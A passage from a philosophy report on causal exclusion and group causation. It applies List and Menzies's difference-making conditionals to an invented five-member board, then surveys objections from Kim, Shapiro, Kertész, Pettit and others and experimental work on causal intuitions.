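- M □→ B and ¬M □→ ¬B
- N □→ B and ¬N □→ ¬B

If the pair for M is true, the positive conditional for N is true too. M and N are both present in the actual world, so the nearest M-worlds and the nearest N-worlds all lie in the innermost sphere. Every N-world is an M-world, because N realizes M. So if B is present in all the M-worlds of that sphere, it is also present in all the N-worlds there.

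The conditionals for M do not imply the negative conditional for N, that B would be absent if N were. In some of the nearest worlds without N, M may also be absent. Those worlds are also among the nearest worlds without M, because M cannot be absent while N is present, so B is absent from them. In other nearest worlds without N, M may be present with a different realizer. The conditionals for M do not determine whether B is present in these worlds, so the negative conditional for N is true only if B is absent from all of them.

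This gives what List and Menzies call their compatibility result. M and N are both difference-making causes of B if and only if:

1. B is present in all the nearest M-worlds, or f_M(w) ⊆ B.
2. B is absent from all the nearest ¬M-worlds, or f_¬M(w) ⊆ ¬B.
3. B is absent from all the nearest ¬N-worlds in which M is present, or f_¬N(w) ∩ M ⊆ ¬B.

To test condition 3, one first finds the nearest worlds without N and then checks which of them contain M. One does not go further out to look for the nearest world where M has some other realizer. If none of the nearest worlds without N contains M, condition 3 is vacuously true.

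All three conditions can hold together, so the revised principle is not a logical truth either. List and Menzies conclude that it is true of some causal systems and false of others, and that people have to check it for each system.

### Exclusion upwards and exclusion downwards

When the revised principle holds and one of the levels contains a cause, that cause can be at either level. In upwards exclusion, familiar from Kim's work, the realizer is a cause and the higher-level state is not. List and Menzies illustrate this by changing the pigeon's training so that she pecks only at crimson. Crimson then satisfies both conditionals, but red fails the positive one, because in some of the nearest worlds with a red target, the target is another shade and she ignores it.

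Upwards exclusion can also happen because the higher-level state fails its negative conditional. Suppose the trainers reward pecks at crimson and at orange, the target is crimson, and the nearest targets that are not red are orange. If the target had not been crimson, it would have been another shade of red, and the pigeon would not have pecked, so crimson satisfies its negative conditional. But if the target had not been red, it would have been orange, and she would have pecked. So red is not a cause, even if the only red targets in the innermost sphere are crimson.

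The general condition, which covers both cases, requires N to be a difference-making cause of B and M to fail one of its own conditionals. M fails the positive conditional when B is absent from some nearest M-worlds without N. It fails the negative one when B is present in some nearest ¬M-worlds that lie outside the smallest sphere containing a ¬N-world. These worlds must lie outside that sphere because, if N is a cause, B is absent from every ¬N-world inside it, so any ¬M-world where B is present has to be further away.

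In downwards exclusion, the higher-level state M is a difference-making cause of B and its actual realizer N is not. This requires that M make a difference to B and that at least one of the nearest ¬N-worlds contain both M and B. If M is a cause, N automatically satisfies its positive conditional, so it can fail only the negative one, which happens when B is present in some nearest ¬N-world. M must be present in that world too, since otherwise B would be absent.

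List and Menzies call the causal relation between M and B realization-insensitive if "B is present in some closest ¬N-worlds that are M-worlds", and realization-sensitive if B is absent from all such worlds. If M is a cause of B, its realizer N is excluded as a cause if and only if the relation is realization-insensitive.

The word "some" makes this a weak requirement. The relation between M and B is realization-insensitive even if a hundred alternatives to N are equally near and B is present in only one of them. The informal gloss, that the effect persists under small changes in how the cause is realized, suggests a much stronger requirement. List and Menzies keep "some" when they restate the result in 2017.

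Requiring M to be a cause partly makes up for this weakness. If the nearest alternatives to N are in the innermost sphere, the positive conditional for M requires B to be present in every one of them where M is present, but M may still be absent from most of them. If they lie further out, the positive conditional does not apply to them, and B can be absent even from most of those where M is present.

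On Kim's causal inheritance principle, a higher-level property gets its causal powers from its realizer on each occasion. List and Menzies show, by contrast, that where the revised exclusion principle holds, a higher-level property can be a difference-making cause only if its realizer is not one. They call such a higher-level property causally autonomous. *The Causal Autonomy of the Special Sciences* (Menzies and List 2010) traces the idea back to the British emergentists, who thought that sufficiently complex systems have causal powers that do not derive from those of their parts. Downwards exclusion is a more modest claim, because the realizer still guarantees the effect and fails only the negative conditional.

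### A board of five

List and Menzies discuss minds and brains, but say that their conclusions apply more generally. The rest of this discussion uses a board invented for this report, simple enough that all the alternatives can be counted.

Five directors vote on a contract. The board approves the contract if at least three vote yes, and the company secretary signs it if and only if the board approves. Let M be the board's approval, N the exact profile (who voted which way), and B the secretary's signature. The distance between two profiles is the number of directors who vote differently in them. To begin with, the innermost sphere contains only worlds with the actual profile.

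Suppose that Members 1 to 4 vote yes and Member 5 votes no. The approval satisfies the positive conditional, since the secretary signs. No single change of vote would end the approval, so the nearest rejections are the six cases in which two of the four supporters switch. The secretary signs in none of them, so the approval also satisfies the negative conditional.

The exact profile fails the negative conditional. Five profiles differ from it by one vote. In four of them a supporter switches and the motion passes by three to two, and in the fifth the dissenter switches and it passes unanimously. The secretary signs in all five, so this is a case of downwards exclusion.

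No particular set of yes votes passes either, whether it includes one, two, three or all four of the supporters. The nearest way for that set not to have voted yes is for one person in it to have switched, and then the contract still has three votes. The looser condition that at least three of Members 1 to 4 vote yes does pass. This is a fact about individuals, but it nearly restates the board's approval, and it is far from the usual picture of certain directors pushing the contract through.

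If only Members 1, 2 and 3 vote yes, the approval is still a difference-making cause, although only just, because any one of the three could have ended it by switching. The exact profile is still not a difference-making cause, because the secretary also signs in two of the five profiles one vote away, where a dissenter switches to yes. Those two are enough to make the relation realization-insensitive, even though the other three lead to rejection.

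At three to two, however, "Members 1, 2 and 3 all vote yes" is also a difference-making cause. If they all vote yes, the secretary signs. In the three nearest worlds where they don't, one of them has switched and the motion fails by two to three. Both this voting pattern and the board's approval are difference-making causes of the signing because the board doesn't approve in any of the nearest worlds where these three don't all vote yes. Condition 3 of the compatibility result is then automatically true.

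So the board's approval is realization-insensitive if we take its realizer to be the whole profile of votes, but realization-sensitive if we take it to be the three supporters' votes. The approval easily excludes the whole profile, because the profile includes the two dissenters' votes, which did nothing to get the contract signed. Anyone who says that a group attitude excludes its realizer has to specify the realizer, and should check whether a less detailed description of the members' votes would pass the test for being a cause.

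The choice of innermost sphere also matters. On the choice made so far, Member 1's vote also counts as a difference-making cause at three to two, since the secretary signed and would not have signed if Member 1 had switched. Widening the innermost sphere to include the profiles one vote away makes her vote fail the positive conditional, because in some of those worlds she votes yes but Member 2 switches and the motion fails. The approval still satisfies the conditional, and so does the condition that Members 1, 2 and 3 all vote yes. The wider sphere therefore rules out her vote because it is not enough for the effect, as it did with Sophie's coloured target. It changes none of the verdicts given above for the four-to-one vote.

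Under a unanimity rule, the board approves only if all five members vote yes. If they do, each of the five nearest profiles has one dissenter, so the board approves in none of them. The approval and the exact profile both satisfy the two conditionals. But they are hardly distinct here, since the board approves in exactly those worlds where everyone votes yes. List and Menzies remark that one might treat realization-sensitivity as a reason to identify a higher-level property with its realizer, and that identification seems right for this board.

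| Rule and vote | One-vote changes, out of five, that leave the approval standing | Changes needed to end the approval | Is the exact profile a difference-making cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, 5–0 | 5 | 3 | No |
| Majority, 4–1 | 5 | 2 | No |
| Majority, 3–2 | 2 | 1 | No |
| Unanimity, 5–0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

The weakness of "some" is clearer if the secretary does not always carry out the board's decisions. Suppose the board again approves the contract under majority rule by four votes to one, but the secretary quietly refuses to sign any contract with fewer than four votes. If only the actual profile is in the innermost sphere, the approval still satisfies both conditionals, because the secretary signed and would not have signed a rejected contract. The relation also counts as realization-insensitive, because the secretary would have signed if the dissenter had switched. But in the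 other four nearest profiles, the board approves by three to two and the secretary does not sign. It seems wrong to say that the board's approval caused the signing when, in four of the five nearest alternatives, the board would have approved the contract and the secretary would not have signed it.

Widening the innermost sphere by one vote fixes this. The sphere then includes cases where the group approves but the secretary ignores the approval, so the approval fails the positive conditional. "At least four members vote yes" satisfies both conditionals. Since it is one way of having a majority, this is a case of upwards exclusion, like that of the pigeon that pecks only at crimson. For a group, the definition gives sensible answers only if the innermost sphere is wide enough to include some changes in how the members vote.

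### Many realizers, but none nearby

The unanimous board's approval has only one realizer, but giving it more would make no difference unless they occurred in nearby worlds. Suppose the company's charter adds that if a flood stops the directors from meeting, its 10,000 shareholders may approve contracts on the board's behalf by majority vote. The approval now has a huge number of possible realizers, so nobody could identify it with five yes votes in a boardroom. On a dry day, however, a world with a flood and a shareholders' vote is much more distant than one in which a single director votes no. In all the nearest worlds without the actual voting profile, the contract still fails.

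The exact profile therefore remains a difference-making cause, along with the approval. The two are now distinct, so this is a counterexample to the revised exclusion principle, and the approval has no causal autonomy from the directors' votes. Arguing from multiple realization alone would give the wrong result here, because multiple realization shows that the approval is a different property from the five votes, but not that it excludes them as a cause.

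The arbitrators' panel also shows this. A unanimous panel's order to pay is far more secure than the divided panel's, but both orders are realization-insensitive on List and Menzies's definition, and both have the same 16 possible realizers. How secure an order is depends on the profiles around the actual one.

Which possibilities are nearby also depends on what counts as a change. So far the distance between two possibilities has been the number of votes that differ, but someone interested in member substitution may instead ask what happens when a new person takes a director's seat. Suppose the realizer of the unanimous approval is that these five people all voted yes, and the nearest alternatives include some where one director has retired and a like-minded successor has voted yes in her place. In those worlds the approval survives and the secretary still signs, so the identities of the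 five voters are not a cause of the signature. The approval is realization-insensitive with respect to who votes but realization-sensitive with respect to how they vote. A company that replaces its directors with people who agree with them may keep its policies for decades, which would show that the particular directors don't matter but would leave open whether their opinions do.

List and Menzies think that the special sciences, such as psychology and economics, typically require higher-level causal relations to survive changes in physical realization, and so that the conditions for downwards exclusion are generally satisfied. They base this on how people ordinarily use causal claims. The presumption is reasonable for minds. If one of a monkey's billions of neurons had fired a millisecond later, the monkey would almost certainly have had the same intention. But on a five-member board, changing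 one vote changes a fifth of the profile, and if the vote was three to two, most such changes would reverse the decision. The presumption therefore does not carry over to small groups. Whether a group's approval depends on its exact realizer has to be worked out from the rule, the margin and the changes that could easily have happened.

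## Why do some philosophers reject that conclusion?

When five directors approve a contract by four votes to one and the secretary signs it, List and Menzies hold that the board's approval caused the signature and that the exact profile of votes did not. Many philosophers find this hard to accept because the directors cast the votes, somebody counted them, and the secretary acted on the result, so the votes seem to have fully caused the signature.

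### Causes that produce their effects

This reaction often rests on a particular view of causation. On a production view, a cause brings about its effect through a process that runs continuously through space and time, and some versions add that the process must carry a conserved physical quantity such as energy. On a difference-making view, the effect need only depend on the cause. Kim wrote in 1998 that the exclusion problem does not require a physical or mechanical conception of causation, but in 2002 he agreed with Barry Loewer that he had been thinking of causation as production. Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo quote both remarks in *Experiments on Causal Exclusion*.

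If to cause something is to produce it, the two conditionals are the wrong test for causation. Lightning that burns down a house is the cause of the fire even if an arsonist was about to burn the house down anyway. Kim could likewise grant that the secretary would have signed after a five-to-nil vote and still insist that the four-to-one vote produced her signature.

List and Menzies complain that people who argue about exclusion seldom use a well-grounded theory of causation. They chose difference-making partly because counterfactual, interventionist and contrastive theories can all accommodate it. Their complaint seems justified in the case of Kim, who relied on the idea of causation as production but left it largely unexplained.

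Defining production in terms of conserved quantities would give the notion some content, but it raises two problems. The first is relevance. A billiard cue passes momentum to the ball and also leaves chalk on it. Both belong to one continuous process, so something besides continuity has to explain why the momentum matters to the ball's dropping into the pocket and the chalk doesn't. Kertész (2019), in *The chances of higher-level causation*, raises this problem and concludes that a difference-making account is better than Kim's, although he criticises List and Menzies's use of it. The second problem is omissions. If a board forgets to renew its fire insurance, no process runs from the forgetting to the unpaid claim, yet the shareholders will blame the board.

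Some philosophers also question whether physics has any use for production. *Structural realism and the relationship between the special sciences and physics* (2008) argues that the exclusion problem gets its force from a false choice between Humeanism and a notion of production that depends on an outdated picture of the physical world. Humeanism is roughly the view that causation is nothing more than regular patterns of events.

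Even if the production view of causation withstands these objections, it gives little help to someone who wants to deny causal power to groups but not to their members. The energy that moves the secretary's pen comes from her muscles, not from Member 1's opinion that the contract is a good one. On a strict production view, then, Member 1's opinion is no more a cause of that movement than the board's approval is.

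### When somebody else would have done it

The production view does better in some cases. Suppose Suzy picks up the only rock and throws it at a window, which breaks. If she hadn't thrown it, Billy would have, and he never misses. Nearly everyone who writes about causation agrees that Suzy's throw broke the window, but her throw fails the negative conditional, because the window would have broken anyway. The less specific fact that one of the children threw the rock passes both conditionals. List and Menzies therefore seem committed to saying that a child's throw broke the window but Suzy's throw did not.

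Everyday causal claims face the same problem. People say that hemlock killed Socrates, though another poison would have killed him too, or that the dog's bark woke the baby, though a slammed door would also have woken her. If causes must be exactly as specific as their effects require, many such claims are false.

Lei Zhong faces this objection as well. In 2014 he proposed a similar pair of conditions to answer a subtler version of the exclusion argument, which assumes that whatever causes a state also causes either the state's realizer or some more general state that it realizes. Suppose a consultant's report guarantees that at least three directors will vote yes, without settling which three. On Zhong's conditions, the report causes the approval but not the exact profile of votes. It also doesn't cause the more general fact that the board reached a decision, since the board would have decided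 against the contract without the report. So the assumption fails, but only because Zhong, like List and Menzies, refuses to count causes that are too specific or too general.

A standby replacement for a group member is in the same position as Billy. Suppose the board approves the contract by three votes to two, and Member 3 is one of the supporters. She has a named alternate who agrees with her about everything. If she had not voted yes, it would most likely have been because she missed the meeting, and the alternate would have voted yes in her place. Her vote then makes no difference, even though the motion passed by one vote and the alternate did not vote. If the company had appointed no alternates, her vote could have counted as a cause. It is odd that an unused appointment should change what caused the signature.

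Lewis handled Suzy's case by letting causation run along chains in which each link depends on the one before. If Suzy hadn't thrown, her rock would not have been halfway to the window. If the rock had not been there, the window would not have broken, because Billy had given up by then. List and Menzies could adopt the same rule, but they might then have to give up downwards exclusion. The exact four-to-one profile makes a difference to which names appear on the tally sheet. If the most likely way for the secretary not to have that sheet is for it to go missing, the sheet makes a difference to whether she signs. The chain rule would then make the exact profile a cause of the signature after all.

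Woodward deals with Suzy by holding fixed the fact that Billy did not throw. If we apply the same method to the pigeon, we hold fixed the absence of every other shade of red. Taking away scarlet then takes away red, so scarlet becomes a cause of the peck. Woodward accepts this sort of result. He has written that he does not regard proportionality as necessary for causation, and that on his view there is no downwards exclusion. So List and Menzies can't simply rely on the plausibility of his theory, because he rejects the requirement that makes their answer to Kim distinctive.

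Could they let proportionality decide which causes make the best explanations, without letting it decide what the causes are? Hemlock, Suzy and Member 3 would all be causes again. The board's approval would explain the signature better than the exact profile does, because it leaves out details that didn't matter. I find this the most natural reading of the pigeon case too, 

but it abandons the claim that the approval excludes the profile as a cause. Many defenders of the special sciences could live with that. List and Menzies could not, if they want to answer Kim by showing that exclusion sometimes runs downwards.

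They could also appeal to context. Perhaps people are comparing the hemlock with no poison at all, in which case it did make a difference. But then the pigeon's scarlet target also makes a difference whenever people compare it with a target that isn't red, and the verdict on a group will vary with what the speaker is comparing it to.

### Counting votes instead of naming voters

The verdict also depends on how one describes the members' contribution. The table applies the two conditionals to several descriptions of the same four-to-one vote, under majority rule with a reliable secretary. It does so first with an innermost sphere that reaches profiles one vote away, then with one that reaches profiles two votes away.

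| Description | A cause, if the sphere reaches one vote away? | A cause, if it reaches two? |
|---|---|---|
| Members 1 to 4 vote yes and Member 5 votes no | No | No |
| Exactly four directors vote yes | No | No |
| At least three directors vote yes | Yes | Yes |
| At least two directors vote yes | Yes | No |
| The board approves | Yes | Yes |

The description "at least two directors vote yes" is too weak to get a contract signed, but it passes with the smaller sphere because no profile within one vote of the actual one has only two supporters. So a sphere wide enough to give sensible results for one description can be too narrow for another.

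The description "at least three directors vote yes" is a bigger problem for List and Menzies. It describes what individuals did, and it passes their test for causation whenever the board's approval does. Under this description, the members' votes are a cause of the signature, and nothing excludes them as causes.

Shapiro makes this objection about minds in *Manipulações Mentais e o Problema da Exclusão Causal* (2011), a Portuguese translation of *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion* (2012). In the monkey study, two patterns of firing realize the same intention because they share an average firing rate. Any change to either pattern that would stop the monkey from reaching has to work by altering that average. Shapiro infers that the average is the true realizer. It makes a difference in exactly the cases where the intention does, so the intention excludes nothing.

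A defender can reply that this realizer fits the board's approval suspiciously well. Anyone who searches the votes for whatever matches the approval will find it, but it may just be the approval described differently. On this reply there is only one property, so the exclusion principle, which concerns distinct properties, does not apply.

Whether there is just one cause depends on the voting rule. Suppose the company could easily have required unanimity for contracts of this size, and the innermost sphere includes that possibility. Under that rule, four votes would not have gotten the contract signed, so "at least three directors vote yes" is no longer a cause, while the board's approval still is. The individualist can reply that "enough directors vote yes under the rule in force" is a cause. The two sides then agree about every testable case and disagree only about whether that phrase describes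 the directors or the board.

Shapiro then considers realizers that share no average, such as two quite different kinds of neuron. In that case, the intention excludes its realizer only if the second kind would have realized the intention had the first been absent. He sees no reason to believe that monkeys have such backup realizers.

With monkeys, it is reasonable to worry that no other realizer would turn up, but organisations appoint deputies and alternates and have rules for filling empty seats. Woodward had a similar worry but made an exception for cases with a specific backup mechanism. A company's rules of succession are such a mechanism, although they guarantee only that somebody will take the seat, not that the newcomer will agree with the person who left.

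Where the newcomer does agree, another of Shapiro's examples applies. A cook tests whether flour thickens gumbo, a Louisiana stew, by replacing it with cornstarch. The gumbo still thickens, but it would be wrong to conclude that flour does nothing, because the cornstarch is doing what the flour would have done. Likewise, a like-minded successor on the board does what the previous member would have done, so the replacement doesn't show that the previous member contributed nothing.

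Part of Shapiro's case is weaker. He associates sensitivity to the realizer with upwards exclusion and insensitivity with downwards exclusion, then asks how both kinds of exclusion could fail, since every relation must be either sensitive or insensitive. But List and Menzies apply the distinction to relations in which the higher-level state is already a cause. When such a relation is realization-sensitive, there are causes at both levels, so their scheme does allow the case he thinks it leaves out.

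Shapiro's own answer to Kim is that it is confused to ask whether an intention causes anything beyond what its realizer causes. Testing this would require changing the intention while keeping the realizer fixed, which is impossible because the realizer guarantees the intention. Likewise, nobody can change the board's decision while holding the votes and the rule fixed. If Shapiro is right, Kim's argument fails even without downwards exclusion, and group attitudes don't need to survive member substitution to escape exclusion.

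Kertész accepts the difference-making framework but argues that downwards exclusion is rarer within it than List and Menzies suppose. He thinks their case depends on treating realization like the relation between scarlet and red, a comparison that Menzies explicitly rejected. Scarlet is one shade of red among similar shades, so a target that wasn't scarlet could easily still be red. Without the comparison, it is unclear why the nearest alternative to a brain state should be another brain state that realizes the same intention. Kertész concludes that a higher-level state with many possible realizers can still be a cause alongside its actual realizer, so multiple realization is not enough for causal autonomy. The flood clause in the company's charter was an example of this.

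His objection has less force against a board with a comfortable majority. Voting profiles, like shades, have close neighbours, which differ by one vote, and when the vote is four to one, all of those neighbours also approve the contract. The objection has more force when a group could reach the same decision by very different routes, such as a board meeting and an emergency order from the chief executive, because nothing guarantees that the group would have taken the second route if the first had failed.

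### Does closure survive?

Kim's argument relied on causal closure, the principle that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. If an intention causes a hand to move and excludes its neural realizer as a cause, it is unclear what physical cause the movement has. Bermúdez and Cahen (2015) argue in *Mental Causation and Exclusion* that Menzies has three ways to respond, none of them acceptable.

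He could admit that closure is false. Menzies said, in the same issue of the journal, that physical effects need not always have physical difference-making causes. List and Spiekermann took a similar view of the social sciences in 2013, treating closure as a principle that may hold in some causal systems and fail in others. Bermúdez and Cahen think no physicalist can accept this. They agree with Kim that if closure fails, a complete theory of the physical world would have to mention nonphysical causes, perhaps even Cartesian souls. Closure is also the main reason to be a physicalist.

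Another option is to weaken closure so that it requires only that every physical effect have a sufficient physical event, whether or not that event causes it. Downwards exclusion is compatible with this version, since the neural state still guarantees the movement. Bermúdez and Cahen object that closure is supposed to support the completeness of physics, the claim that nobody has to look outside physics to explain a physical event. If the intention explains the movement, one does have to look outside physics. If the neural state explains it, then a state can explain an event that would have happened without that state, and they think nearly everybody rejects this.

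The last option is to say that all mental causes are realization-sensitive, so that the neural state is always a cause too. But then the hand would fail to move in the nearest cases where the intention has a different realizer, yet might move in more remote ones, a result Bermúdez and Cahen call bizarre. Nonreductive physicalists rely on multiple realization in nearby circumstances, which this option would also rule out.

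Weakening closure looks like the best of the three. The no-gap argument supports the weaker principle just as well. The objection from explanation is also less secure than it looks, because Suzy's throw explains the broken window even though Billy would have broken it if she hadn't thrown. This example is awkward for List and Menzies, because they require a cause to pass the test that Suzy's throw fails. They would have to say that her throw can explain the breakage without causing it.

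Group causation is easier to reconcile with closure than mental causation is. The corresponding principle about individuals holds when the board votes four to one, because the votes and the people who carry out the rule are together sufficient for the signature. The fact that at least three directors voted yes can satisfy even the stronger demand for a difference-making cause among the individuals. So someone who believes in group causation does not have to claim that the board adds a force of its own. But the more readily one counts such broad facts about individuals as causes, the fewer cases of downwards exclusion remain.

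### Pettit's alternative

Pettit and List wrote *Group Agency* together, but they use different models of how group attitudes relate to effects. Pettit's *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem* develops the idea, from his earlier work with Jackson, that a higher-level property can "program for" an effect. It does so when its actual realizer gives rise to a realizer of the effect and any other possible realizer would also have given rise to one. The name suggests a computer program, which ensures that some electronic process or other will put a letter on the screen, while the circuits carry out that process.

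Pettit defines difference-making in the same terms. A property makes a difference when its presence programs for the effect and its absence programs for the effect's absence. The board's approval meets both requirements, because the secretary signs if the motion passes and doesn't if it fails, no matter which directors voted for or against it. So in this case the approval matters to the signature on both models.

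Jackson and Pettit's account differs from List and Menzies's about what else matters. On the first, the fact that at least four directors vote yes also programs for the signature, since the contract gets signed under every profile of votes that fits this description, although this fact makes no difference to the signing. The exact profile programs for the signature too, because the contract gets signed whatever is going on in the directors' neurons as they vote that way. Many levels can program for one effect without competing, so the approval does not exclude the profile. The profile keeps a certain priority, since it is the realizer that produces the effect. Pettit can therefore say that the votes got the contract signed, while List and Menzies say that the exact profile of votes did not cause it.

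The word "any" in Pettit's definition makes programming more demanding than realization-insensitivity, which needs only one suitable alternative nearby. This helps with the secretary who quietly refuses to sign any contract with fewer than four votes. Some approvals would leave the contract unsigned, so approval does not program for the signature, and we can conclude this without choosing an innermost sphere. Taken literally, though, "any possible realizer" demands too much. There will always be some remote situation in which an approved contract goes unsigned, such as one where the office has burned down. The model therefore needs a limit on which realizers count, and setting that limit raises the same difficulties as choosing which possibilities are nearby.

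*Playing Pong with the Mind?* uses the early computer game Pong to challenge the program model. When the ball on the screen meets the bat, it flies back, but the images don't push each other, since the computer draws both. The chapter argues that the program model still counts the first event as a cause of the second, although their relation is intuitively epiphenomenal, like that between a shadow and the next shadow. If so, difference-making accounts may have the same problem, because the ball would not have come back if it had missed the bat.

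One reply is to distinguish the coloured patches on the screen from the positions stored in the computer's memory. The game carries on with the monitor unplugged, so the patches do nothing to keep it going. The stored positions do, because the computer uses them to work out what happens next. A board's approval looks more like the stored positions, at least where the secretary checks the minutes before signing. It would look more like the patches if she took her orders directly from the chairman and the board's approval only appeared in the annual report.

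### What people say about causes at two levels

Kim claimed that the exclusion problem arises from "a perfectly intuitive and ordinary understanding of the causal relation". Blanchard and colleagues tested whether ordinary people have that understanding. They ran three online experiments with a total of 608 American participants, after excluding those who failed comprehension checks. In the main story, lizards on a fictional planet get a harmless condition called arteritis when they eat a plant called a yorgi. Some participants read that all yorgis consist of the same heavy molecules, which bump against the artery walls and crack them. Others read that a second kind of yorgi consists of sharp molecules that tear the walls. In both versions, a lizard then eats a yorgi made of the heavy molecules and gets arteritis.

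In the first experiment, 68 people had to choose between "because it is a yorgi" and "because it is made of alpha-molecules". If Kim is right about intuition, people should choose the plant kind less often when it has more than one realizer. Instead, they chose it more often. They mostly chose the molecules when all yorgis were alike, and were about evenly split when there were two kinds of yorgi.

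The second experiment let its 322 participants say that both answers were true. It also varied the wording, asking why the yorgi "made the difference", "caused" the arteritis or "physically produced" it. These are the percentages for the story with two kinds of yorgi (and for a similar story about rocks), among participants who agreed that the plant or rock is nothing more than its particles.

| Wording of the question | Both are true | Only the particles | Only the plant or rock kind |
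|---|---|---|---|
| Made the difference | 54.8 | 22.6 | 22.6 |
| Caused | 70.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Physically produced | 77.4 | 12.9 | 9.7 |

Most participants saw no conflict between the levels. Describing causation as production did not make them side with Kim, which is surprising if his argument appeals because of that idea of causation. List and Menzies got a little support, since participants were more likely to credit only the higher level when it had two realizers than when it had one, but only a minority did so under any wording.

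In the third experiment, with 218 people, arteritis also came in two forms, and the researchers also asked what had caused the tiny holes in this lizard's arteries. Depending on the wording, 64 to 71 percent named only the molecules as the cause, compared with 10 to 19 percent when there was one kind of yorgi. People seem much more willing to say that a general state caused a general effect than that it caused a specific one.

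The two conditionals give a similar result for the board. The approval is a cause of the signature, but it isn't a cause of the minutes' listing Members 1 to 4 as supporters, because the board could easily have approved the contract with different supporters. The exact profile is a cause of that entry. So whether the group attitude or its realizer counts as the cause depends on the effect in question, and a critic and a defender of group causation may both be right about different effects of the same meeting.

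These results undermine Kim's appeal to ordinary intuition, but they can't show that his principle is false, because most people could be wrong about what causation requires. They are also awkward for List and Menzies, who use their pigeon example to elicit the intuition that scarlet is not the cause. However, Blanchard and colleagues point out that List and Menzies's main argument rests on the usefulness of difference-making in science and in practice, which a survey of intuitions can't refute. The experiments also used plants and rocks rather than minds, partly because some people doubt that minds are physical, and each kind had at most two realizers, with a mechanism described for each. The researchers suspect that people may be less inclined to call the lower level a cause when there are many realizers or the mechanism is hard to specify. Group attitudes can have many realizers, since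 16 different profiles produce an approval on a board of five.

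## Could facts about the members explain everything the group attitude explains?

An auditor asks a company secretary why she signed a contract. She can say that the board approved it, or she can list the five directors and how each voted. Both answers may be true, and both may name causes, but the auditor may wonder whether the first adds anything to the second. Someone can believe that groups have attitudes, and that these attitudes have effects, while thinking that a full enough account of the members would explain everything the group attitude explains.

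### When a regularity outlasts the people in it

In political science's version of this dispute, methodological individualists explain political events by what individuals do and how they interact, while holists think that states, institutions or cultures matter in their own right. List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, try to reconcile the two views. They accept that political phenomena result from the attitudes and behaviour of individuals, but hold that a description of individuals does not always capture every property that matters to an explanation. If a social regularity is robust to changes in its individual-level realization, the explanation has to be nonreductionist, meaning that it has to refer to the higher-level property. If the regularity is not robust to such changes, an individualistic explanation may be enough.

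On this view, facts about individuals can fix every social fact without explaining every social fact. The criterion is weaker than downwards exclusion. A person could accept it and still think that the exact votes caused the secretary's signature, because the criterion concerns only which answer the auditor needs.

List and Spiekermann take their examples from ethnic conflict, social-network theory and international relations. An invented village shows how the criterion works for a network. Five households live by a river, and each passes on any news to the households it talks to. The village is connected if a chain of conversations links every household to every other. A flood warning given to any one household reaches all five if the village is connected, and misses at least one if it is not. The households form ten pairs, and each pair either talks or doesn't, so there are 1,024 possible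 patterns of who talks to whom. The village is connected in 728 of them.

Suppose the five households talk in a ring, each with its two neighbours. Ten small changes are possible, since any of the five pairs who talk could stop and any of the other five could start. The village would stay connected after any one of them. Someone could explain the spread of the warning with an accurate list of who told whom, but the warning would have got round without any one of those conversations. By the criterion, the explanation has to mention that the village was connected.

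Suppose instead that one of the five is a shopkeeper, and the other four talk only to her. The village is still connected, but if any of the four stops talking to her, that household hears nothing. "The shopkeeper told everybody" is now a good explanation, and it names an individual. The village has the same higher-level property in both cases, and everybody hears the warning in both. What differs is how much of the effect would have survived a slightly different set of conversations. (Even with the shopkeeper, six of the ten small changes are harmless, because they only add a conversation. So "robust", like "realization-insensitive", needs a stated range of changes before anyone can apply it.)

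The same reasoning applies to ethnic conflict. After a riot, investigators can often name the man who threw the first stone. If any of a hundred quarrels that month would have started a riot, his act explains why it began on a Tuesday outside the bakery, but the hostility between the two communities explains why there was a riot at all. The claim that other quarrels would have started a riot needs evidence, for example that similar quarrels led to riots in similar towns. A historian can't establish it from the course of this one riot alone.

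### Counting members instead of naming them

An individualist can object that "connected" is only shorthand for a fact about who talks to whom, and that individualist explanations don't have to name particular people. An economist who says that umbrella sales rose because many people expected rain explains the sales by what individuals thought, without identifying any of them. So the group-level explanation that List and Spiekermann call for may just be an individual-level explanation that doesn't name the individuals.

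Under majority rule, a five-member board approves a proposal exactly when at least three of its directors do, which happens in 16 of the 32 possible voting profiles. Any change of votes that preserves the board's approval also preserves the fact that at least three directors approve. So no experiment that changes only the votes could show that the board's approval is more robust than this fact about its members.

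The discursive dilemma does not help the realist here. For the arbitrators' panel, the obvious condition, that at least two members think the builder owes compensation, holds in only ten of the 16 profiles that lead to an order under the premise-based rule. But the individualist can use a slightly longer condition, that at least two members accept p and at least two accept q. This holds in all 16, including the six in which most members think the builder owes nothing.

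A count of supporters does worse as an explanation when the voting rule can vary, as it did when the company might have required unanimity. Suppose the charter might have required three, four or five votes. Of the 16 profiles with at least three supporters, all 16 lead to a signature if the charter requires three votes, six if it requires four and one if it requires five. The board's approval leads to a signature under all three rules, so it supports a wider regularity than the count does.

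The difference grows when the procedures have less in common. A supplier might have three corporate customers. At one, the board approved the purchase by majority vote. At another, the chief executive approved it alone. At the third, the managers are honouring a decision by directors who have since left. The supplier expects all three to pay because all three companies agreed to buy. No count of supporters explains this expectation in all three cases. The individualist can say that in each company the people with authority did what its rules require for a purchase. This is probably true, but it is hard to see how it differs from saying that each company agreed to buy. The individualist has matched the realist's explanation by including the company's rules in the description of the members.

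The vote-count objection therefore succeeds against the argument for group-level explanation based on the fact that the group attitude survives changes in who voted which way. It is weaker when the attitude also survives changes in the procedure. To answer that case, an individualist has to either find something in the members that stays the same when the procedure changes, or deny that anyone can change the procedure without changing the members.

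### Accepting a conclusion without believing it

*How to Be a Redundant Realist* supplies a candidate for what stays the same. A redundant realist thinks that groups really do have beliefs, but that facts about them reduce readily to facts about members. The paper is a reply to List and Pettit's *Group Agency*, and it breaks their main argument into two premises and two conclusions:

1. Group agents must often believe what few of their members personally believe.
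2. A group agent's belief in some propositions must often "depend on" its members' attitudes to different propositions.
3. So facts about group agents are not readily reducible to facts about individuals.
4. And the dependence is so holistic that nobody can predict facts about group agents from facts about their members.

According to *How to Be a Redundant Realist*, the conclusion about reducibility does not follow. The first premise concerns personal belief, but the group's belief in a proposition may consist in the members' weaker attitudes to that same proposition. In the builder's case, Members 2 and 3 don't believe that the builder owes compensation, but both may be willing to let it stand as the panel's ruling. If the panel's judgment consists in all three members letting the ruling stand, then it reduces to their attitudes. The theory also explains why groups so often believe what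 few members believe, since people let many things stand that they would not have chosen. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* criticizes List and Pettit for never discussing theories of this kind, which are popular in the literature on joint belief.

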